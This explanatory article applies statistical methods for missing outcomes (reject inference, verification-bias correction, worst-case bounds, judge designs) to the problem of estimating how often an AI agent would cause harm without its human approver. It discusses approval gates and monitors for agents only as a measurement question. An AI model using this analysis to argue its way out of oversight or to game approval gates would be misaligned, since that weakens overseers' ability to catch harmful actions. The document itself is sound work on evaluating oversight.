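Few lenders can afford to accept everyone, so credit analysts have long used reject inference, which means guessing the outcomes of refused applicants. In the crudest version, the analyst assumes that all of them would have defaulted. In extrapolation, the analyst trains a model on accepted applicants, uses it to label each refused applicant as good or bad, and trains a second model on everyone. Parcelling is similar but lets the analyst assume that refused applicants are riskier than accepted ones with the same score.

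Lenders rarely find out whether such guesses were right, but these two datasets contain the true outcomes. Crook and Banasik found that extrapolation changed the share of applicants classified correctly by less than half a percentage point, whatever the cutoff, and called extrapolation "both useless and harmless". They thought that knowing the share of bad loans among all applicants accurately would have helped, but extrapolation didn't estimate that share well enough. This is discouraging for anyone judging an agent from an approval log, because the equivalent of that share is the agent's stand-alone error rate.

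Kozodoi and colleagues tried nine methods of correcting a scoring model and checked them against the random loans. They measured the share of loans that would be bad if a lender accepted the 20% to 40% of applicants the model rated safest. A model built from accepted applicants alone gave 23.9%. Only three of the nine methods improved on this, one of them by less than 0.1 percentage points. Assuming that every refused applicant would have defaulted raised the figure to 31.4%. The best result, 22.1%, came from their own method, which fills in guessed outcomes only for refused applicants who are neither too similar to accepted ones nor too different from them.

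They had more success using guessed outcomes to measure a model than to train one. Their procedure takes each refused applicant's probability of default from the lender's existing score and uses it to draw a random outcome. It then measures the model's performance on accepted and refused applicants together, and averages the results over many draws. When the model was measured on accepted applicants alone, its AUC was off by about 0.12. With the guessed outcomes, the error fell to about 0.01. The error in the predicted share of bad loans, again with the safest 20% to 40% accepted, fell from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3.

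The 3.6-point error is far smaller than Monedo's 27-point gap, probably because a new model that also refuses most people would accept applicants similar to those Monedo had already accepted. The error can be much larger, though. In the researchers' simulation, an estimate based on the accepted cases was that 1% of such loans would go bad, when the true figure was 21%. Removing an agent's approver is like accepting every applicant, so the 27-point gap is the closer comparison.

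Monedo's circumstances also favoured reject inference. Its approval process was fully automatic, so its database probably held most of what had influenced each decision, including a score for every refused applicant. When a person approves an agent's actions, the log usually contains only a yes or a no, and the person may have relied on unrecorded information. Kozodoi and colleagues simulated this situation by letting hidden information override some of the model's decisions. Their estimates became less accurate as the overrides increased, but stayed more accurate than estimates that ignored the refused applicants.

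Some lenders look up how refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders instead of guessing. *Sample selection bias in acquisition credit scoring models*, by Barakova, Glennon and Palvia, studied this practice with American credit bureau records and found that ignoring refused applicants significantly affected the accuracy of forecasts. The nearest equivalent for an agent is a blocked action that a person later carries out by hand. A company could collect such cases cheaply, but people are more likely to carry out the blocked actions that were safe.

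### Patients whom doctors chose to test

In medicine the gap is usually in the opposite direction, because doctors order a confirming test for patients who look ill, while lenders and approvers see outcomes for cases that looked safe. Judging from tested patients alone therefore makes an illness seem more common than it is and the first test seem better at detecting it.

Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction for this verification bias in 1983. It groups patients by their first test result, calculates what share of the patients in each group who had the confirming test were ill, and applies that share to the whole group. Suppose 1,000 patients have a scan, and doctors then biopsy most of those with a positive scan and a few of those with a negative one.

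| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Ill among those biopsied | Estimated ill in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 100 | 80 | 40 | 50 |
| Negative | 900 | 90 | 3 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 170 | 43 | 80 |

Among the biopsied patients, the scan detected 40 of 43 illnesses, or 93%. After the correction, the estimate is 50 of 80, or 62.5%. The estimated share of patients who are ill also falls, from 25% to 8%. These figures depend heavily on the three ill patients with negative scans, each of whom represents ten people in the corrected estimate. A fourth such patient would lower the scan's detection rate to 56%.

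The correction assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, those who had a biopsy are as likely to be ill as those who did not. An approver's knowledge can easily make the equivalent assumption false. Suppose that in the running example a simple rule flags 1,000 of the 10,000 proposals as risky. The approver approves 700 flagged proposals, of which 35 cause harm, and 8,904 unflagged ones, of which 65 cause harm. Applying those two rates to all 1,000 flagged and 9,000 unflagged proposals gives about 116 harmful actions, or 1.16%, but the true rate is 4%. The correction barely changes the estimate because it gives blocked flagged actions the same harm rate as approved flagged ones, even though the approver blocked them because they looked worse.

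*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) shows how much this kind of hidden knowledge can mislead, using records from an American emergency department. After 2,437 visits, doctors sent patients for cardiac catheterisation, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries. After another 65,854 visits, patients had neither that examination nor a stress test. A death or other serious cardiac event followed within 30 days in 49.7% of the first group and 12.7% of the second. The combined rate was 14%, so an estimate from catheterised patients alone would have been more than three times too high. Treatment may also have affected these rates.

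Schubert and colleagues then trained three AI models on electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, to predict which of the catheterised patients would need a stent or bypass surgery. The models had AUCs of 0.74 to 0.77 among these patients. Among the untested patients, their AUCs for predicting serious cardiac events were between 0.38 and 0.48, which is worse than chance and means that patients with higher scores tended to be less likely to have a serious event.

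The size of this drop is hard to interpret because the outcome differed between the two groups. The researchers also tested models trained on data from a Chinese hospital, using serious cardiac events as the outcome for both groups. The model for acute coronary syndrome, a broad category that includes heart attacks, had an AUC of 0.57 among catheterised patients and 0.52 among untested ones. For unstable angina, which can occur without any change in the ECG, the figures were 0.40 and 0.31. But the model for heart attacks caused by a blocked artery had a higher AUC among untested patients (0.71) than among catheterised ones (0.63). So a model's performance among catheterised patients can understate or overstate its performance among untested ones.

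The researchers attribute the reversal to doctors knowing things that the ECG does not show. A patient with a normal-looking ECG usually goes for catheterisation only if something else, such as symptoms or a blood test, is worrying. Among catheterised patients, a normal ECG can therefore accompany serious illness, and a model trained on them learns to treat normal ECGs as dangerous. In a simulation, the reversal happened only when testing depended strongly on the hidden information, and it disappeared when the simulated doctors chose patients at random. Reweighting the tested patients by what the model could see left the AUC at 0.38, while using the hidden information as well raised it to 0.64. Schubert and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen as evidence that performance measured only on patients with known outcomes can differ substantially from performance on everyone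 a model is meant for.

An approver can create the same kind of reversal. Suppose an agent proposes to delete 100 files, and 40 of the deletions would destroy the only copy of something important. The approver checks the backups and approves 50 deletions, one of which does harm. The same approver hardly reads the agent's emails before approving them, and 3% of them do harm. In the log, deletions have an error rate of 2% and look safer than emails. A company that used the log to decide which actions no longer needed approval would start with deletions, although 40% of them would do harm if nobody checked the backups.

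### Payments let through on purpose

The payment company Stripe has dealt with the problem by deliberately letting some suspicious payments through. Its fraud model gives each payment a risk score, and Stripe blocks those with high scores. In the 2018 talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Michael Manapat explained that Stripe could no longer tell how well the model was working, because it never learned which blocked payments were fraudulent. A new model trained on a later year's payments also looked much worse than its predecessor, because the old model was already blocking payments that year.

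In the simplest version of Stripe's solution, the company lets through a random 5% of the payments its model would have blocked and counts each one as 20 payments in the analysis. Manapat illustrated this with invented figures for a million payments. The model gives low scores to 900,000, of which 10,000 are fraudulent. Of the 100,000 with high scores, 5,000 go through and 4,000 of those prove fraudulent, which implies 80,000 fraudulent payments among all the high-scoring ones. The fraud rate is 1.1% among payments the model accepts and 9% among all payments, and the model catches 89% of the fraud.

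Stripe has not published the real gap, so its experience is better evidence for the method than for any particular size of error. Fraud is also much rarer in practice than in Manapat's example. Stripe's *How we built it* reports that about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent and that the system wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. At those rates, about half of all blocked payments would be legitimate even if the system caught every fraud.

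Letting fraud through costs money, so Stripe began letting through a larger share of the payments just above the cutoff, where the model was least certain, and very few of those with the highest scores. This was cheaper, but it made the results unstable. A payment that had a one in 10,000 chance of going through counts as 10,000 payments, and Manapat showed that estimates jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the 90-day analysis period.

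Software makes the decisions in automated approvers such as the classifier in Claude Code or OpenAI's Auto-review, as it does in Stripe's model. Their operators could therefore also release a random share of blocked actions and record the probability of each release. A mistaken release would be tolerable for a small refund or a draft email, but not for an action that might delete a customer database, so outcomes for such dangerous actions would still be missing.

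Manapat also warned that the calculation works only if the cases are independent. A fraudster whose card is declined may try it ten times in a row, so Manapat recommended allowing or blocking all the payments in a session together. Agents also try again after a refusal, and their later steps build on earlier ones. To learn what an agent would do alone, an operator might have to release a whole task at random, which is much riskier than releasing a single action.

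## What range of stand-alone error rates fits the log?

Stripe let some blocked payments through on purpose. A company that has never done this with its agent's blocked actions has no outcomes for them, but its log still rules out most values of the stand-alone error rate. In the running example, the agent alone could not have caused harm in either 0.5% or 10% of cases, whatever the 396 blocked and rewritten actions would have done.

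### The worst-case range

In economics, *Anatomy of the Selection Problem* (Manski, 1989) examines what researchers can learn about an average when they observe the quantity for only part of their sample. The data do not determine the average. But if the quantity has a lowest and a highest possible value, researchers can bound the average by replacing every missing value with the lowest and then with the highest.

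Harm is a simple case, because Y is either 0 or 1. Let q be the share of the blocked and rewritten actions (the stopped actions, for short) that would have caused harm if they had run as proposed. The stand-alone error rate h is then

h = 1.00% + q × 3.96%

If none of the stopped actions would have caused harm, h is 1.00%, which comes from the 100 harmful approved actions. If all the stopped actions would have caused harm, h is 4.96%. Economists call these limits worst-case bounds. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) explains that they rest on no assumptions about the missing outcomes and so give the widest range consistent with the data.

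Every rate between the two ends fits the log equally well, each with a different approver behind it.

| Harmful actions among the 396 stopped | Stand-alone error rate | Catch rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | 0% | 4.0% |
| 100 | 2.00% | 50% | 3.0% |
| 198 | 2.98% | 66% | 2.0% |
| 300 | 4.00% | 75% | 1.0% |
| 396 | 4.96% | 80% | 0% |

The approver in the top row stops only harmless actions, and the approver in the bottom row stops only harmful ones. Both leave the same log, so the log is not enough to determine the stand-alone error rate. Any calculation that uses only the log must give the same answer for every row, so it can be right for at most one.

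Recording more details about each action does not narrow the range. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, state that in general, without restrictions on how cases were selected, the missing cases of each kind can have any rate from 0 to 1 without contradicting the data. A log could describe every stopped refund in detail, including the customer's postcode, and still fit both ends of the range.

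The width of the range equals the share of proposals that the approver stopped, however many proposals there are. People approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, so the range for those prompts would be three percentage points wide. Users reject 39% of its plans, so the range for plans would be 39 points wide.

Applied economists have made little use of worst-case bounds, mostly because the bounds allow for patterns of missing data that hardly anyone would expect. They can be more useful for agents, whose approvers usually stop only a few percent of proposals, so the bounds are narrower. Whether they are narrow enough depends on the decision. In the running example, a company that would accept harm in up to 5% of actions could remove the approver without knowing anything about the stopped actions. A company that would accept only 0.5% could rule the agent out, because the approved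 actions alone bring the rate to 1%. If the limit were 2%, the log would not show whether the agent met it.

The method also needs a limit on how bad a single outcome can be. Suppose the company measures lost money instead of counting harmful actions, and no refund can lose it more than 1,000 dollars. The 396 missing outcomes could then add between 0 and 39.60 dollars to the average loss per proposal. If the agent can delete a customer database and nobody can set an upper limit on that loss, the average has no upper limit either.

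### Sampling error and the rule of three

The worst-case range shows what would remain unknown even with unlimited data. A real log also has sampling error, because another 10,000 proposals from the same agent would probably not contain exactly 100 harmful approvals and 396 interventions. To allow for this, an analyst can extend each end of the range by 1.645 standard errors, which gives 95% confidence of covering the true rate. The usual multiplier of 1.96 is unnecessary because the true rate cannot lie beyond both ends at once.

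For the running example, this gives 0.84% to 5.32%. With a million proposals at the same rates, it would be 0.98% to 5.00%. More data can bring the range closer to 1.00% to 4.96%, but cannot make it narrower than that.

The two kinds of uncertainty are easiest to confuse when a log contains no harm. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, the approver passes 960, and none of those causes harm. If each approved action independently has probability p of causing harm, the chance that n actions cause none is (1 − p)ⁿ. It falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is very close to −3. The 95% upper limit on the harm rate among approved actions is therefore about 3/960, or 0.31%.

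Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use in drug safety, where it gives an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that never appeared in a drug's trials.

The 0.31% figure applies only to approved actions. Anywhere from none to all 40 of the stopped actions could have been harmful, so the worst-case range for the agent alone is 0% to 4%, or up to about 5% with sampling error. Quoting 0.31% as the agent's maximum stand-alone error rate could therefore understate it by a factor of 16. *Missing data as data* makes a similar point about burglaries. If 99% of a city's residents report no burglaries, burglary is at least rare, but the same report from only 10% of residents would be much less reassuring.

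Even for approved actions, many promotion schemes collect less evidence than the rule requires. The AWS scoring window covers 50 actions, and 50 actions without harm give an upper limit of about 6% on the rate of harm. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 actions without harm. If one misunderstanding tends to spoil every action in a task, the actions are not independent. In that case, 960 actions from 48 tasks may provide little more evidence than 48 independent observations, and the upper limit is closer to 6% than to 0.31%.

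*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly, and for how long, researchers looked for harm before reporting that a treatment caused none. The same questions apply to an approval log. Deleting a backup, for example, looks harmless until somebody needs it. If 50 of the approved actions in the running example had caused harm that nobody noticed, the true worst-case range would be 1.50% to 5.46%. The bounds assume nothing about stopped actions, but they do assume that the log correctly records which approved actions caused harm.

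### What assumptions add

To narrow the range, we have to assume something about the stopped actions, and the result is only as credible as that assumption. The table shows the results of several such assumptions for the running example, where the true rate is 4%.

| Assumption about the stopped actions | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Includes the true 4%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00% | 4.96% | Yes |
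| At least as risky as approved actions | 1.04% | 4.96% | Yes |
| Between 1 and 10 times as risky | 1.04% | 1.41% | No |
| Between 1 and 50 times as risky | 1.04% | 3.06% | No |
| 50% to 90% would have caused harm | 2.98% | 4.56% | Yes |

The assumption that stopped actions are at least as risky as approved ones, known as monotonicity, is usually easy to defend. It holds whenever the approver's catch rate is at least as high as the false-block rate. It could fail if the approver stopped anything unfamiliar and passed harmful actions that looked routine. But the assumption barely narrows the range of error rates, because it implies only that at least about four of the 396 stopped actions would have caused harm.

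A limit on the risk ratio narrows the range much more, but the limit is hard to choose. In the running example, the stopped actions were about 73 times as risky as the approved ones. In lending, the ratio was about three for the rejected orders that the Belgian mail-order company filled anyway, and about two at Monedo, so a limit of ten would have seemed generous to anyone who had studied lending.

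Ratios of refused to accepted risk from lending are a poor guide to agent actions because bad loans are common. A default rate cannot exceed 100%, so if 39% of accepted borrowers default, refused applicants must be less than three times as risky. The same ceiling allows stopped actions to be up to 96 times as risky as approved ones if 1.04% of approved actions cause harm.

The approver's accuracy is a better guide, through the odds of harm, meaning the number of harmful actions for each harmless one. The odds among stopped actions divided by the odds among approved actions equal

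c(1 − f) / [(1 − c)f]

In the example, where the catch rate c is 75% and the false-block rate f is 1%, the odds ratio is 297. The odds of an error rise from about 1 to 95 among approved actions to about 3 to 1 among stopped ones. The formula does not include the agent's error rate, so a company that has tested its approver can use the formula to check whether a proposed limit is plausible. A risk ratio of at most ten would imply a much less accurate approver than the one in the example.

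Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, built a general method around assumptions like these. For each combination x of recorded features, let r(x) be the error rate among approved cases and s(x) the share of cases that were stopped. If stopped cases are between Γ₁ and Γ₂ times as risky as approved cases with the same features, the overall rate for x lies between

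r(x) × [1 + s(x)(Γ₁ − 1)] and r(x) × [1 + s(x)(Γ₂ − 1)]

Setting both Γs to 1 means assuming that approved and stopped cases with the same features are equally risky, and the range shrinks to a single value. Setting Γ₁ to 0 and Γ₂ high enough for every stopped case to be harmful gives the worst-case bounds. Trying values in between is a sensitivity analysis, which shows how much the answer depends on the assumption.

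Many earlier methods instead limit how far unrecorded information could have changed the decision. Rambachan and his co-authors argue that such a limit is hard to reason about when the decisions were made by judges, doctors or managers. For an approval log, too, it seems easier to discuss how dangerous the stopped actions were than how far an unlogged phone call changed an approver's chance of saying no.

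Their method can also use a proxy outcome, a related result that exists for every case. For example, a lender may know whether someone it refused a mortgage later defaulted on a credit card. This requires assuming that the proxy matches the true outcome as often among refused applicants as among accepted ones. The lender cannot check that assumption because it has no mortgage outcomes for refused applicants.

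Rambachan and colleagues tried the method on personal loan applications to a large Australian bank. In an analysis that ignored unrecorded information, an existing credit score looked more accurate for higher-income applicants than for lower-income ones. The researchers then calculated how different the unobserved cases would have to be for that gap to disappear. They call this the breakdown level and leave readers to judge whether it is plausible.

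A breakdown level is often more useful than a range, because nobody has to choose Γ in advance. If the company in the running example will accept a stand-alone error rate of 2%, its decision depends on whether more than 100 of the 396 stopped actions (about a quarter) would have caused harm. That threshold corresponds to a risk ratio of 24. People who know the work may be able to judge with some confidence whether the true share is above a quarter, even if they can't tell whether it is 50% or 90%.

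The most direct approach is to assume a range for the share of interventions that were warranted, as in the table's last row. Each change of ten percentage points in that share changes the stand-alone error rate by about 0.4 points. But to support such a range, someone has to examine the stopped actions, and that person may misjudge them too.

### Bounds for each type of action

A single range for all of an agent's actions can hide which kinds of action are risky. Suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 proposals only read data, and the approver approved all of them and none caused harm. The other 2,000 write data, and they account for all 100 recorded harms and all 396 interventions.

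| Type of action | Proposed | Stopped | Recorded harms | Approved-action error rate | Worst-case range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 8,000 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Write | 2,000 | 396 | 100 | 6.2% | 5% to 24.8% |
| All | 10,000 | 396 | 100 | 1.04% | 1.00% to 4.96% |

No outcomes are missing for the reads, so the only uncertainty is sampling error, and by the rule of three their error rate is below about 0.04%. On this evidence, the company could stop asking for approval of reads. If it also stopped asking for approval of writes, it would be accepting harm in at least one write in 20 and possibly one in four. The combined range doesn't show this difference, and it would look reassuring to a company with a 5% limit. It also changes with the mix of work. If half of the agent's actions were writes, and each type stayed as risky as before, the range would become 2.5% to 12.4%.

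Separating the types does not narrow the combined worst-case range, because the 396 outcomes are still missing, but it does make assumptions more informative. For example, assuming that stopped writes were at least as risky as approved writes would raise the lowest possible rate for all proposals from 1.04% to 1.25%.

Separating reads from writes also makes the risk ratio more plausible. Stopped actions were 73 times as risky as approved actions overall, but only 12 times as risky as approved writes, because much of the original difference came from comparing stopped writes with harmless reads. Limiting the ratio to ten within each type would allow an overall error rate of up to 3.47%. This is still below the true 4%, but much closer than the 1.41% allowed by applying the same limit to all actions together.

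This is a good reason to compute bounds by type, but an analyst can divide the log too finely. A type with 15 proposals has so much sampling error that its range means little. If the approver stopped every proposal of some type, such as deleting a customer database, the range for that type is 0% to 100%. Including those proposals in a larger group would produce a narrower range, but only by mixing them with other kinds of action.

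### Judges with and without an algorithm

A bail experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, shows how much a comparison can establish when neither side's error rate is known. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) studies the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scores arrested people on their risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. The scores use age and roughly eight facts about criminal history, but not race or gender. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation either to require cash bail or to release the person on a signature bond, a promise to return without any deposit.

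The researchers randomised whether the judge saw the recommendation. Their interim data cover 1,891 first arrests from about 40% of the trial's cases. They judged each decision by what the person would have done on a signature bond. Releasing someone who then commits a crime is one kind of error, and requiring cash bail from someone who would not have committed one is the other. The judge's cash bail decisions hide the second kind of error, just as an approver's interventions hide false blocks.

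Randomisation gets around this when the question is whether the recommendation helps the judge. The two groups of arrestees should contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and the judge releases 570 who stay out of trouble without the recommendation and 580 with it. The number of such people who were given cash bail must then be ten lower in the group with the recommendation, although nobody knows what either number is. In general,

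change in unnecessary bail = −(change in correct releases)

Because wrongful releases appear in the data, the experiment identifies how much the recommendation changes the judge's total error rate, but not the total with or without it. A company could run the same experiment with its approvers by showing a risk warning on a random half of proposals. This would show whether the warning helped, provided that the agent did not know which proposals carried one, but it would not reveal the agent's stand-alone error rate.

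The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, but the researchers could still compute its recommendation for every case and compare it with the judge's decision. An earlier version of the study (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) lists the counts from this comparison for the 943 cases in which the judge did not see the recommendation.

| Judge's decision | Algorithm's recommendation | Cases | Effect on the comparison |
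|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | None, because both are right or both are wrong |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | None, for the same reason, although the outcome is missing |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 195 | Known, because the judge released the person |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 89 | Unknown |

Only the 89 cases in the last row create uncertainty about which of the two made more errors. In each of them one was right and the other wrong, so every case can swing the comparison by two errors. If ℓ is the cost of an unnecessary bail decision relative to a wrongful release, the width of the bounds is at most

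(1 + ℓ) × share of cases in which the judge required bail and the algorithm would not have

When the judge saw the recommendation, this happened in only 70 of 948 cases, or 7.4%. Because cases were randomly assigned to the two groups, the researchers could use both groups to tighten the bounds. With both errors counted equally, the range for the difference in error rates is no wider than about 15 percentage points, before sampling error. The bounds on each separate error rate would be wider, since they also depend on the cases in which the judge and the algorithm both chose cash bail. For an algorithm that released everyone, the formula for its own error rate becomes Manski's worst-case range, which is also the range for an agent without an approver.

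Such bounds can still give a definite answer. The algorithm recommended cash bail for 195 people whom the judge released, and the judge imposed it on 89 people whom the algorithm would have released. Even if bail was unnecessary for all 89, the algorithm would have imposed more unnecessary bail than the judge as long as more than 89 of the 195 stayed out of trouble.

The study found something close to this. The algorithm alone would have required unnecessary cash bail substantially more often than the judge, while the difference in wrongful releases was generally not statistically significant. For new crimes, the judge's decisions were preferable if an unnecessary bail decision counted at least 1.78 times as much as a wrongful release. Below that weight the comparison was ambiguous, and the algorithm was not clearly better at any weight tested, from 0.01 to 100. For new violent crimes, the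 threshold in the earlier version is 0.35, so the judge's decisions were preferable even for people who considered unnecessary bail a much smaller mistake than wrongful release.

When shown the recommendation, the judge agreed with it about 5.6 percentage points more often, but none of the changes in error rates was statistically significant.

The researchers also looked for kinds of cases in which the judge should simply follow the algorithm. They counted only those where doing so would reduce errors even if the missing outcomes were as unfavourable as possible. They found very few, all with high scores and a warning of violence, and the gain was 0.4 percentage points. An agent's operator could use the same rule and let an action type run without an approver if even the upper end of its range of error rates is acceptable, as it was for reads in the earlier example.

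Ben-Michael and colleagues ran the same comparison with Llama 3, an open language model from 2024. The model received the PSA's inputs, chose between bail and release, and was also harsher than the judge. Much stronger models have since replaced Llama 3, so this result is now of historical interest. Anyone with the data could repeat the comparison today with a newer model, since it requires only that model's decisions on the old cases.

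The study has two limits that matter for agents. It judges decisions only by what would happen after release, ignoring the effects of cash bail on people. It also assumes that a decision in one case does not affect another, so the researchers used only first arrests. For approval logs, too, that assumption is least safe in long tasks.

### When one gate beats another on every assumption

Liu, Molinari and Velez ask more broadly whether an algorithm that serves two groups of people is on the fairness–accuracy frontier. An algorithm is on this frontier if no other algorithm can reduce one group's error rate, or the disparity between groups, without making something else worse. Missing outcomes make this hard to check because they affect the error rates of both the current algorithm and every possible alternative.

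They fill in the missing outcomes as favourably as possible to the current algorithm, by assuming it would have been right about every missing case. If a rival still has lower error rates for both groups and is no less fair, it is better under every possible set of missing outcomes. They also show how to construct the rival with the largest guaranteed improvement.

Leaving fairness aside, the same reasoning can show which of two approval gates makes fewer errors. Suppose a company tests a new gate on the proposals from the running example. The new gate would block 70 of the 100 harmful actions that the approver passed, but also 20 harmless ones. It would allow 30 of the 396 actions that the approver stopped. On the assumption most favourable to the approver, that all 396 interventions were warranted, the approver made 100 errors. The new gate would make 80: the 30 harmful actions it misses,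 the 20 harmless ones it blocks and the 30 it wrongly allows. Its advantage would be at least as large under any other assumption about the stopped actions, so the company can prefer it without knowing its error rate.

The published result applies only to outcomes with two values, with accuracy measured by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by whether both groups receive each decision equally often. It also excludes kinds of case with no observed outcomes, such as an action type that approvers always block. Liu and colleagues describe the paper as preliminary and have yet to publish applications to real data. To identify a single frontier instead of bounds on it, they need to assume that cases with the same recorded features are equally risky whether or not anyone observed their outcomes, and that every kind of case had some chance of having its outcome observed.

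An agent with no approver would carry out all 396 stopped actions. If we make the assumption most favourable to the approver, that all of these actions would cause harm, the comparison can never favour removing the approver. If missed harms and false blocks count equally, removing the approver would reduce the number of errors only if fewer than 198 of the 396 interventions were warranted. If a missed harm counts ten times as much as a false block, fewer than 36 would have to be warranted. The log is consistent with any number of warranted interventions from 0 to 396.

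## Can differences between approvers reveal what blocked actions would have done?

Many organisations divide approval work among several people, some of whom say yes more often than others. If the organisation assigns proposals to approvers at random, every approver faces the same mix in the long run. A lenient approver's log then contains outcomes for kinds of action that a stricter colleague would have stopped. Economists call studies built on this idea judge designs, because many courts assign cases to judges more or less at random.

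### Three approvers and one agent

Suppose three approvers each receive 10,000 randomly assigned proposals from the same agent. Every figure in the table is a share of all the proposals an approver received.

| Approver | Approved | Approved and harmful | Stopped | Worst-case range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 94% | 0.6% | 6% | 0.6% to 6.6% |
| Middle | 96% | 1.0% | 4% | 1.0% to 5.0% |
| Lenient | 98% | 1.6% | 2% | 1.6% to 3.6% |

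Because the approvers faced the same mix of proposals, all three ranges are for the same stand-alone error rate. That rate must lie where the ranges overlap, between 1.6% and 3.6%. Both limits come from the lenient approver's log, and the other two logs don't narrow the range.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* proves a general version of this result. It treats the choice of decision-maker as an instrumental variable, which is something that changes the decision but has no other connection with the outcome. For each combination x of recorded features, the limits are

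lowest rate = the highest value, across approvers, of P(approved and harmful | x)

highest rate = the lowest value, across approvers, of P(approved and harmful | x) + P(stopped | x)

Without stronger assumptions, the data cannot narrow this range any further.

Working feature by feature helps when approvers are lenient about different kinds of actions. Suppose half of an agent's proposals are emails and half are file changes. One approver stops 1% of the emails and 9% of the file changes, and another does the reverse. Each stops 5% of proposals overall, so either log alone gives a range five percentage points wide. Using the first approver's log for emails and the second's for file changes narrows the range to at most one point.

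### Contraction

Contraction, the method introduced in *The Selective Labels Problem*, uses a lenient decision-maker's cases to test a stricter rule. Suppose the company wants to know whether a new automated gate would do better than the middle approver, who passes 96% of proposals. It starts with the 9,800 actions that the lenient approver passed, because it knows what all of them did. The gate ranks these by predicted risk, and the company removes the riskiest 200, which leaves 9,600, as many as the middle approver passed. If 90 of the 200 were harmful, 70 of the original 160 harmful actions remain. The harmful actions passed by the gate would then be 0.7% of all proposals, compared with 1.0% for the middle approver.

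The calculation doesn't require guessing any missing outcomes, and it allows for unrecorded information that influenced the approvers. But it assumes that the gate would also block the 200 actions that the lenient approver blocked. If the gate would allow some of them, the 0.7% applies to the gate and the lenient approver together.

The paper tested contraction on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice. Several of the same researchers applied similar reasoning to bail in New York City in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017). The study used records of 758,027 people arrested between 2008 and 2013 and an algorithm trained to predict who would fail to appear in court. It divided judges into five groups by leniency. Compared with the most lenient group, stricter judges jailed an extra 13 percentage points of defendants and reduced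 failures to appear by 18.7%. If they had chosen the extra defendants in order of predicted risk, they could have achieved the same reduction by jailing only an extra 6.3 points, or a 32.9% reduction by jailing the full 13.

These comparisons only add people to jail whom lenient judges had released, so their outcomes are known. The paper's best-known estimate is that the algorithm could cut failures to appear by 24.7% without jailing more people, which would mean releasing some defendants whom judges had jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated what those defendants would have done from the outcomes of released defendants with similar records. They report similar findings under fairly extreme assumptions about what judges knew that the data lacked, but the estimate still depends on an assumption about how jailed defendants would have behaved, which the comparisons with lenient judges avoid.

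Contraction works by removing actions from the lenient approver's log, so it can test any gate that approves up to 98% of proposals. It cannot test removing the approver altogether, because the log has no outcomes for the 2% that this approver blocked.

### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

If no approver approves every action, an analyst can still measure how harm rises with the approval rate across approvers and extend the trend to 100%. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, did this for New York City. To compare how judges treated white and Black defendants who posed the same risk, they needed to know what share of each group would commit misconduct if judges released everyone. Misconduct meant missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended.

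Their data cover 595,186 cases and 268 judges. For each judge and each group, they estimated the release rate and the misconduct rate among released defendants, adjusting both rates for the courtroom and time of the hearing. They plotted the misconduct rate against the release rate, fitted a curve and read off the misconduct rate at a release rate of 100%. They tried a straight line, a quadratic and a "local linear" fit, which here gives most weight to the most lenient judges. The last column below averages the two groups by their number of cases.

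| Estimate of misconduct | White defendants | Black defendants | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed among those released | 26.6% | 33.2% | 29.9% |
| Straight line, everyone released | 33.8% | 40.0% | 37.0% |
| Quadratic, everyone released | 31.9% | 39.4% | 35.8% |
| Local linear, everyone released | 34.6% | 43.6% | 39.3% |
| Worst-case range | 20.4% to 43.7% | 23.1% to 53.6% | 22% to 49% |

All three curves imply that the released defendants' record understates the risk by six to nine percentage points. Judges released 73% of defendants, so these estimates imply that 52% to 65% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct. The estimates for all defendants differ by up to 3.5 points, which is small compared with the 27-point worst-case range. The more flexible curves give less precise estimates. For white defendants, the standard error is 0.7 points with the straight line and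 2.1 points with the quadratic.

Arnold and his co-authors checked the method on a quantity they could observe for everyone. They used the defendants' recorded characteristics to predict misconduct, extrapolated the average prediction among released defendants to the case where everyone is released, and compared the result with the true average prediction for all defendants. The two were close, although the local linear fit's 95% interval narrowly missed the true figure for white defendants. A company could run the same check with risk scores for its agent's proposals. But the check covers only recorded information, so it could succeed even if approvers were stopping the worst actions for reasons missing from the log.

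In *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2025), Arnold, Dobbie and Hull later used the same random assignment of judges to build risk algorithms. They found that correcting for the missing outcomes made predictions more accurate.

### What the curve assumes about the last 2%

For the three approvers in the example, a straight line fitted to the approved-and-harmful shares reaches about 2.1% at full approval, and a quadratic reaches 2.4%. The two estimates are close, but they depend on very different assumptions about the 2% of proposals that the lenient approver stopped.

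| Method | Stand-alone error rate | Harmful share of the last 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible | 1.6% | 0% |
| Straight line | 2.1% | 23% |
| Quadratic | 2.4% | 40% |
| Highest possible | 3.6% | 100% |

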